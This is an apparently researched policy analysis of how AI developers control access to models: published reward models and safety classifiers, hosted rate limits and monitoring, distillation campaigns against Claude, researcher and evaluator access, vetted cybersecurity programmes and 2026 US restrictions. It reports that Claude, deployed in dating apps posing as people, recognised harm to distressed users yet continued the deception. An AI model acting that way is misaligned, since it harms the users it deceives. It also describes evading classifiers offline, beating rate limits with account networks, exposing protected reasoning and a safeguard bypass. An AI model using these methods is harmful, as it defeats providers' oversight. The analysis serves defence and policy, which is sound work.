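None of the OpenAI, Peking or NVIDIA documents on these releases gives misuse as the reason for withholding a main model. OpenAI had given that reason for withholding the full GPT-2 in 2019 but did not repeat it a year later. Stiennon and colleagues warned that people could use their method to train models that manipulate beliefs or write abuse, but they described this as a risk of the method, not as a reason to withhold the larger model.

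The developers do not cite cost as a reason for withholding models either. OpenAI described the computation required as an obstacle for other researchers, since reinforcement learning for its larger summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days). Developers may well keep their best models for commercial reasons, but in these documents they mention commercial use only as a reason to publish. NVIDIA promoted Nemotron-4 as a way for companies to generate training data for their own commercial models.

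### Where the policy protects and where it fails

Withholding the main model protects its capabilities as long as the published reward model does not contain them. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a trained language model and adding a layer that outputs a score. Stiennon and colleagues did this, and their reward models were the same size as the language models they were used to train. Most of the original network remains in the reward model, along with much of what it learned, so publishing a reward model built from a secret language model could reveal a large part of what the developer meant to withhold.

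The danger is greater with generative reward models because they already write text. NVIDIA made the Ultra reward model from an early version of Ultra, so publishing the reward model and withholding Ultra would have made little sense. Safety classifiers raise the same problem. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* includes tests of the classifiers as chatbots, since anyone who downloads them can use them that way. OpenAI made them from its open gpt-oss models without adding data on biology or cybersecurity, and concluded that its earlier worst-case estimates for those models still applied.

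Developers can avoid this leak by building the reward model on a language model that is already public. But Malik and colleagues' findings suggest that a reward model works best when it is from the same family as the language model it trains, so the most effective reward model may also reveal the most. NVIDIA used a Qwen-based reward model to train Nemotron 3 Super, which shows that developers can use a reward model from a different family, but it did not report how much this reduced performance.

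Withholding the trained model prevents little misuse if comparable models are public. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra performs about as well as other leading open models, including ones from China. A person who wants a harmful assistant can start with any of these. A published cost model would help someone who lacked only a way to score answers, but few people are likely to be in that position, because removing refusals does not require a reward model. Publishing the reward model therefore adds little to the risk of misuse in such cases.

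#### When the published classifier guards a live product

Publishing the same classifier that protects a developer's own service creates a different risk. An attacker can reword harmful text on a private computer until a version passes the classifier, then send only that version to the service. The developer never sees the failed attempts, which could have alerted it if they had been made on the hosted service. If each rewording independently has a 2% chance of passing, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one that does. Real attempts are not independent, but a patient attacker can make far more than 100.

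In the summarisation experiment, heavy training against a fixed reward model produced text that scored well but that people disliked. An attacker could similarly search for harmful text that a fixed safety classifier labels as safe. Some defenders of openness would answer that outside researchers can find and report the same weaknesses. This helps if the developer keeps updating the live classifier, but an attacker can keep studying the old copy for any weaknesses that the new version shares.

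OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping gpt-oss-safeguard, which is public, separate from Safety Reasoner, which screens content on its own services. Attackers also do not know the exact policy text that Safety Reasoner applies, and OpenAI can change it quickly. The protection is still uncertain, because the two systems use the same approach and may make some of the same mistakes. OpenAI's announcement compares their accuracy but does not report how often text that gets past one also gets past the other. A developer could measure that overlap before publishing a classifier, and keep at least one unpublished filter on the live service to catch text that an attacker has already tested against the public one.

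## Hosted access with rate limits and monitoring

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has other controls besides an unpublished filter. It can check who its users are, limit their use, screen their text and close their accounts. Once an answer leaves the service, the developer cannot control what the user does with it, including training another model on it.

### One request through the service

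A programmer who wants a hosted model to find a bug first opens an account with an email address and a payment card, and the provider may ask for proof of identity. Their program then sends the request with a key, a secret code that links it to the account. The service counts the request against the account's rate limit, and a classifier screens the text. Another classifier screens the model's answer before the service returns it. The provider usually keeps a log of the exchange. Software or staff can later review the logs and suspend the account.

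| Stage | What the provider can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity check | Contact and payment details, sometimes an identity document | Whether the account holder is the person sending requests |
| Rate limit | The number and size of an account's requests | Their purpose, or the same person's other accounts |
| Input screening | The request and the conversation sent with it | What the user will do with the answer |
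| The model | The same text, and any reasoning the model writes | Facts about the user that are not in the text |
| Output screening | The answer | Whether a harmless answer is part of a harmful project |
| Logging | Text, times and account details over a long period | Activity on other companies' services |
| Review | Patterns across many requests and accounts | Patterns in text that the provider has deleted |
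| Suspension | Further attempts from the blocked account | A new account under another name |

Identity checks are weakest when someone uses another customer's account. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes resellers who used keys stolen from legitimate companies, which would already have passed any check. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Some services that resell many companies' models also make users harder to identify by automatically obscuring details about them, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

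Screening works best when the harm is visible in the text. Anthropic generally releases its models with classifiers that check inputs and outputs, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company concedes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences against jailbreaks.

Even a perfect filter would miss harm that does not appear in any single exchange. The September report describes a group of dating apps in which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude, Anthropic's language model, posing as a person. The apps charged users for messages, and Claude sent about 2.36 million of them in two weeks. The operator's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, so neither the deception nor the charges were visible from inside a conversation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled,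 Claude recognised harm in its written reasoning, for example to users in acute distress, but continued in character. A provider can detect a scheme like this only by looking at the account and the business behind it.

### Zero data retention

Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. A contract may still let the provider keep text that a classifier has flagged. Screening can continue because classifiers process the text before it is deleted. However, the provider cannot compare this week's requests with last month's, or search old requests after discovering a new kind of misuse.

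Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which looks harmless alone but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. A provider that has deleted the text of requests must find such a pattern from timing, volume and payment details. These can be enough, since shared payment methods and synchronised traffic helped expose one of the groups in that report. A provider could also label each request by subject as it arrives, then keep the label and delete the text.

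Customers have good reasons to want their logs deleted. While investigating misuse, Anthropic found working passwords for other organisations' systems and the names and email addresses of hundreds of people, many of whom probably did not know that their text had reached Anthropic. Logs detailed enough to reveal misuse can also harm honest users if they leak. Zero data retention is therefore easier to justify for an identified hospital or law firm than for a new account with a free email address.

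### The distillation campaigns against Claude

Shevlane's case for structured access depends on stopping users from rebuilding a system without its restrictions. Users can try this through distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic, like most of its competitors, does not let customers use its models to copy them.

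In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. They mostly wanted to copy Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

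The campaigns then grew. In September, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic had seen no attempts against its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public.

Anthropic argues that a distilled copy is dangerous because the original's safeguards do not carry over. It also reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even if the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects. The company has an interest in this argument, because the accused firms are its competitors and it campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. The US agencies' advisory supports the general account and names all three companies from the February report, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu).

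### Why a limit on each account does little

A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, an account can send in a given period. It keeps one customer from using up the service's capacity. It also limits how much a single abuser can obtain before someone notices, though a group that can open more accounts can get around it.

If copying a model's behaviour takes $Q$ queries, and each of $N$ accounts may send $L$ queries a day, the time needed is

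$$T = \frac{Q}{N \times L} \text{ days}$$

Anthropic's February figures give $Q$ = 16 million and $N$ = 24,000. Anthropic did not publish the accounts' daily limits, so the limits below are illustrative.

| Daily limit for each account | Time with one account | Time with 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 queries | About 4,400 years | 67 days |
| 100 queries | About 440 years | 6.7 days |
| 1,000 queries | About 44 years | 16 hours |

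The calculation assumes that every account was active throughout. But Anthropic closed accounts and the resellers replaced them, so fewer than 24,000 may have been working at any time, in which case the campaigns would have taken longer. Even so, the average account needed to send only 667 queries in total. By contrast, an honest researcher with one account, sending 100 queries a day, would need 500 days for an experiment that requires 50,000 answers.

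Daily request rates per account can be estimated from the September report. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests over 20 days through more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 per account per day. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, or about 6 per account per day if it used them equally.

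A limit of 100 a day would not have affected the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account. Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to maintain its peak. That may have been achievable, since Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 at once. A limit low enough to stop such campaigns would also make the service useless to most paying customers.

Suspending accounts faster is more promising. If the provider closes each account after $s$ days, a campaign of $Q$ queries with a limit of $L$ per account per day needs $Q/(L \times s)$ accounts. With 16 million queries and a limit of 100 a day, that is about 5,300 accounts if each lasts 30 days, but 160,000 if each lasts one day. The campaign's cost then depends on the price of an account, so identity checks that can be beaten still help if they make each new account more expensive.

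Anthropic has closed some accounts within two hours of an attack starting, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Closing an account this quickly achieves little if the user can exhaust a day's allowance in the first few minutes, so a provider also needs limits by the minute or hour. The US agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest.

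Closing accounts one at a time may not stop an organisation that has others to use. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. Campaigns also spread their requests across several companies' services, so each company sees only part of the activity. The agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers share what they find.

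### Outputs and functions that providers withhold

A provider can also make each answer less useful for copying, for example by withholding token probabilities, which raises $Q$ instead of lowering $L$. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but the user normally sees only the one it outputs. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 7%. A user who sees only the output would need about 650 queries to estimate the 7% to within about one percentage point. If the service returns probabilities, one query is enough.

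Probabilities can also reveal the reward implied by an aligned model. If the starting model is public and the hosted service returns the probability of any answer the user supplies, outsiders can calculate this reward with the formula from Rafailov and colleagues, without the aligned model's weights or the reward model. This is much harder if the service shows only the few most likely tokens at each step.

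Fine-tuning is riskier because it can remove safety training even from a closed model. A provider can screen the training examples and test the altered model before anyone uses it, but screening is unreliable because even examples with no harmful content can weaken safety behaviour. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, recommend evaluating a model separately for each form of access, since a model safe enough to offer as a chatbot may not be safe enough for fine-tuning access.

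Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people trying to copy a model value this text highly. 许 reports an Anthropic experiment in which a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on its full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while a copy trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic now returns summaries of the reasoning. It has also stopped newer API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation that contains protected reasoning, because attackers used such edits to expose the reasoning. A classifier blocks other attempts, and accounts that keep trying get tighter limits.

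Anthropic announced the results in October 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the measures cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying, more precisely, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure excludes ordinary answers, and Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects. A score of 71.8% after distillation also suggests that summaries are still useful to a copier, but judging how useful would require the same model's score before distillation.

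Some of the copying has probably moved elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because Zhipu's staff judged their safeguards weaker. Defences are also expensive. According to 许, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and acknowledged that doing nothing is easier for a company, because distillers are paying customers.

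A provider can keep its reward model private so that competitors cannot train against it, but customers can still get reward scores by asking the hosted language model to grade answers. DeepSeek did this in the campaign that Anthropic reported in February, giving Claude written criteria and using its grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude as a judge. A provider could forbid grading, but many honest customers use language models to check work, and their requests would look much the same.

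### What researchers need and what they get

The same restrictions affect people who study safety. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, investigated how much access safety research requires. They divided access into five categories: sampling (sending prompts and reading outputs, sometimes with probabilities), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and getting background information such as training data or related models. They classified 66 safety papers by the access each used and interviewed 12 researchers.

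| Research area | Papers | Own organisation's model | API only | Open model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Alignment research aims to make models behave as users want, and almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model. Interpretability research aims to explain how a model works inside, which often required reading or changing its internal calculations. No paper in either area relied on an API alone. Evaluation research measures what a model does, and prompts and answers are often enough for that.

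Bucknall and Trager's sample exaggerates how much safety research happens inside companies, because they began with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. Of the 66 papers, 37 came from private firms. The small number of API papers might also reflect how new these services were in early 2023. The interviews give better evidence that access was the obstacle. Seven of the 12 researchers, all working mainly at universities, said that access often decided which projects they pursued. One researcher could not study how fine-tuning changes behaviour, because the hosted models did not allow it and the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune.

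Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who ran a sound experiment and attributed the model's behaviour to training on human feedback. The author then learned from credible sources that the model had never had such training, which invalidated the explanation.

One proposal recommends research APIs for sufficiently trusted people. These would show output probabilities, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available, provide more information about each model, and offer sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. The proposal depends on vetting because the public would not get all of this access.

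In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) used documents and interviews to examine the access offered by OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. Several companies subsidised API use, and many allowed some fine-tuning. Researchers often could not get base models, sets of related models, or the filters that surround a model. None of the companies shared information about how people used their products.

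Harrington and Vermeulen also found that researchers could lose their accounts for safety testing. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests requires sending them, and a monitoring system may treat this as misuse. Few of the companies had an adequate appeals process. Each company also chose which researchers to help, so it could favour projects that suited its priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended faster appeals for researchers and, in the longer term, an access programme run by an independent body.

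Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, point out that restricting access now could waste the best period for safety research if today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not. They also note that companies are basing access decisions largely on theoretical risks and benefits because there is little evidence on either side.

Since then, measures against distillation have made some research harder. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because these were the routes fraudsters exploited most. Researchers who study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers now get only a summary of that reasoning. Where protected reasoning is involved, researchers with newer accounts also can't run the ordinary experiment of editing an earlier part of a conversation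 to see how the model responds.

Researchers may also have to pay for blocked requests. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that these can include legitimate requests. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, so a customer who sends 50,000 would have fewer than 50 wrongly blocked. The rate could be much higher for people who study reasoning, because their prompts resemble those the classifier is meant to catch.

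The US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less valuable. This would be worse for research than a refusal, because a researcher wrongly suspected of distillation wouldn't know the answers had been altered and might publish false findings. A provider that adopts this measure should exempt known researchers or visibly refuse in uncertain cases.

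Downloadable models have improved outside access in the meantime. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for instance, outsiders can study how alignment training changed a large model, but they still cannot use it to find out whether a different, hosted model is safe.

### Repeating an experiment on a hosted model

Researchers need to repeat experiments to find mistakes and measure change. A hosted service makes this difficult because its answers depend on both the model and hidden instructions, filters and settings that the provider can change without replacing the weights. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most companies disclosed too little about both their model versions and these additional parts.

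Suppose a team sends 1,000 harmful requests to a hosted model in March and the service refuses 62% of them. In September, the team sends the same requests to the same model name and the service refuses 71%. The nine-point difference is unlikely to be chance, since it is more than four times its standard error of about 2.1 points. But the team cannot tell whether the provider retrained the model or added a stricter filter. This matters to anyone deciding whether a training method works, because a filter could hide a model that has become less safe.

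A fixed version number can guarantee the same weights, but the filters may still change unless the provider gives them version numbers too. To help detect such changes, researchers can save every answer with its date and settings, and run the same test on a downloaded model. If the downloaded model's results stay the same, they can rule out a fault in their own software.

Once a provider retires a model, nobody can repeat the experiment or try a new prompt, though saved answers let others check the original analysis. Kembery and Reed suggest that companies commit in advance to the conditions under which they would withdraw a form of access, and consider how to reduce the burden on the people who rely on it. For research, providers could usefully promise a minimum period of availability and enough notice to finish experiments. They may have to withdraw a dangerous model at once, so they cannot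 make such a promise unconditional.

A hosted service may be running a different company's model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. If so, anyone who tested Moonshot's Kimi model through the affected service may have measured Claude instead. DeepSeek selected some of these requests by checking which coding software had sent them, so two researchers using different software could have got answers from different models. Researchers can avoid this by running the model themselves, if the company has published the weights.

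### Hosting a reward model instead

A developer could host a reward model in the same way. Monitoring it would be quite different from monitoring a language model, because it would return scores instead of text.

| What a user might do | Signs in a hosted language model | Signs in a hosted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Seek dangerous instructions | Harmful requests and answers | None, since a score contains no instructions |
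| Copy the model | Many similar requests aimed at a few skills | Heavy use, which is also normal for honest training |
| Train another model to be harmful | Requests for harmful examples | Scored answers that become more harmful over time |

Output screening would therefore be unnecessary. Input screening would have a new problem, because honest users of a safety reward model have to send it harmful answers, and blocking these would defeat the purpose of the service.

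Rate limits would also be hard to set. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts. A team that scored eight answers to each prompt would need about 248,000 scores for a single pass, which would take 248 days at a limit of 1,000 a day. The provider would have to give honest teams high limits, and someone copying the reward model could use the same limits to collect scores for training a substitute. Returning only the order of the answers would reveal less per request, but it would still provide the labels for a new set of preference pairs.

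The provider's best evidence of misuse would be the direction of the scores. The average cost of a language model's answers should fall during training if a team is using the cost model to make it safer, and rise if someone has reversed the goal. The provider could track this from the scores alone, even after deleting the text. Researchers deliberately collecting harmful answers to test a defence would cause false alarms. The provider would also miss a user who scored a fixed set of answers once and reversed the labels privately, because those requests would look like an ordinary evaluation.

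Hosting protects a reward model less well than a language model, although a reward model is also less useful to a misuser. Auditors would lose more from hosting than misusers would, because they could test the model's scores but could not examine or repair the model itself. Where comparable reward models can already be downloaded, a hosted one mainly helps people who lack the hardware to run their own.

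## Accredited access for vetted people and organisations

Controls on a hosted service mainly check what users type, and a researcher testing a defence may type the same things as a criminal. With accredited access, the provider also checks who applicants are, what work they do and why they need more access than the public gets before granting it.

Companies have taken accredited access furthest in cybersecurity, which has the same dual-use problem as safety datasets. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it or a criminal exploit it, much as the same preference pair can train a model to refuse or comply.

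### More capability, fewer refusals or deeper access

Some programmes give vetted users a model that nobody else can use, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for programming. Other programmes offer a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive about security work, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5.

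A model can give vetted users extra capability by refusing fewer requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Mythos 5 users therefore gain the capabilities that Fable 5's safeguards block. Hardly anyone would need accreditation if those safeguards could perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

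Safety researchers often need deeper access, such as token probabilities, fine-tuning or the weights themselves, which calls for different checks. A bank's security team may be safe to trust with a permissive hosted model, because the provider can cut off access, but it might not be able to protect a copy of the weights from theft.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders repair important software before attackers had models as capable as Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover usage.

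By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model found flaws faster than people could verify and repair them.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before using the model.

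The number of flaws shows that a small vetted group can do a great deal of useful work, but it doesn't measure how much harm the restriction prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the model. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the benefit of the head start depended on the repairs that partners finished in that time.

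Choosing partners by the size of a possible disaster favours large organisations. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so the 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand. Anthropic later set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Many of these maintainers could not pay Glasswing's prices, even though large companies depend on their software.

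### Applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic selected the first partners for Project Glasswing, while its Cyber Verification Program takes applications. In October 2026, the company replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers, all of which now include Mythos models. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
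|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised practice attacks and the tools for them | Authorised practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
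| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation sends one application through an administrator, who gives its legal name, address and registration number and proves their own identity. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access also requires professional evidence. A testing firm can qualify for review with one strong piece of evidence, such as a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, advertise its services publicly and show recent client work. A company's internal team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers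 evidence on a website that the applicant does not control, and usually rejects screenshots.

These checks are much stronger than a download form that accepts whatever the user types, but some are weaker than others. Anthropic can compare an ID with a face or look up a certificate, while it asks organisations to attest that they have security measures such as background checks and organisation-controlled devices. It also relies on each organisation to choose its own users. If fifty organisations filled their Red Team seats, 3,750 people would gain access, and the quality of the checks on them would depend largely on their employers.

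Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use the model for clients must apply again for each service. After approval, an administrator usually has to assign the access to particular staff. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose this access until it removes the extra users. No tier permits extortion, interference in elections or attacks that destroy data on a large scale. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to watch for misuse.

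#### Refusals and appeals

A refused applicant can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Someone who asks for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Reapplying is useful when the first application lacked a document, but the company that refused the applicant decides the case again. An outside appeal would matter even if Anthropic rarely made mistakes, because when malicious applicants are rare, even careful vetting can refuse more honest people than malicious ones. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 applicants are malicious, and reviewers catch 90% of them but wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants. They refuse 9 malicious people and 99 honest ones, so about 92% of the refusals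 are mistakes.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar system, which had three levels in May: the public GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. Vetted defenders can analyse malware and check repairs with less interruption, but the safeguards still block stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

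OpenAI demonstrates the difference between levels of access with a published flaw in a tool for building websites. When a user asked for code that demonstrated the flaw, the public model refused and offered safer help. The model with trusted access wrote the code and a vulnerable test server, but declined to use the code against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live test and tried it successfully on a local test service.

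The request for the live test gave a web address but no evidence that the user owned the site. A permissive model cannot establish ownership from the conversation, so the provider depends on what it learned when it vetted the user. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

Anyone who steals a vetted user's account gets access without being vetted. OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection from 1 June 2026. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into revealing their login details. Anthropic will require similar protection even for Defense Access from 15 December 2026, when it will also stop accepting long-lived access keys.

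Programmes for academics can be larger. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* that ChatGPT for Academic Researchers would start with 10,000 participants. Free use lowers the cost of experiments but does not meet the need for deeper access.

### The government restrictions of June 2026

Until June 2026, the companies largely decided whom to trust. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave the US government a part in the decision. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", but it also created a process for examining powerful models before release.

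Under President Trump's executive order on AI, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had cyber skills advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). A draft from May had allowed 90 days (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together, and the order did not authorise compulsory licensing (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The law firm Ropes & Gray considered the order voluntary in form but saw "mandatory implications" in the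 institutions it created (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

#### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. On 12 June, the company received a government directive under export-control powers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

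The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, this bypass added almost no risk.

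Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an outsider agreed. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that he had found no risks beyond those that other public models pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

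#### Approved customers only

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to redeploy Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In a letter quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners".

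The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. There were roughly 20, and OpenAI did not name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to the government's request but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". It called the restriction temporary and expected wider availability within weeks.

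The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. For several days before that, some organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public could not use the safer one. One likely reason is that officials could check a short list of US organisations, but nobody could quickly check the nationality of Fable 5's users.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupted harmless programming requests more often, so the fix for a problem that Anthropic considered minor inconvenienced ordinary users.

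#### The case for and against the restrictions

The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos could find flaws that hackers might exploit. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, complained that the warning had alarmed officials but accepted that there was "some truth" in it. If a government restricts a model only after an attack, it is too late to prevent that attack.

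This argument supports early testing better than it supports what the government did. The directive sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone intends a crime, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing who got new models company by company, with no law, process or oversight. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

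The uncertainty continued into September, when The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the government's trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America. An organisation that does not know the rules for admission cannot prepare a good application or challenge a refusal.

Anthropic has since greatly widened access to its models. In April, about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. By December, an individual with a paid account could apply for access to one through Defense Access and might get an answer in two days. The US government still helps review every application for Specialized Access.

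### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators examine the model itself, whereas security teams use it to examine other software. Evaluators may therefore need to see things that even a trusted customer does not. METR, for example, tests how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines how developers could give evaluators this access safely. The report, for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. It uses three levels of access.

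| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it helps the evaluator do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts, answers and basic documents | Find visible weaknesses |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities, and sometimes fine-tuning | Draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss |
| White-box | Weights, internal calculations, training data and development records | Assess risks most accurately |

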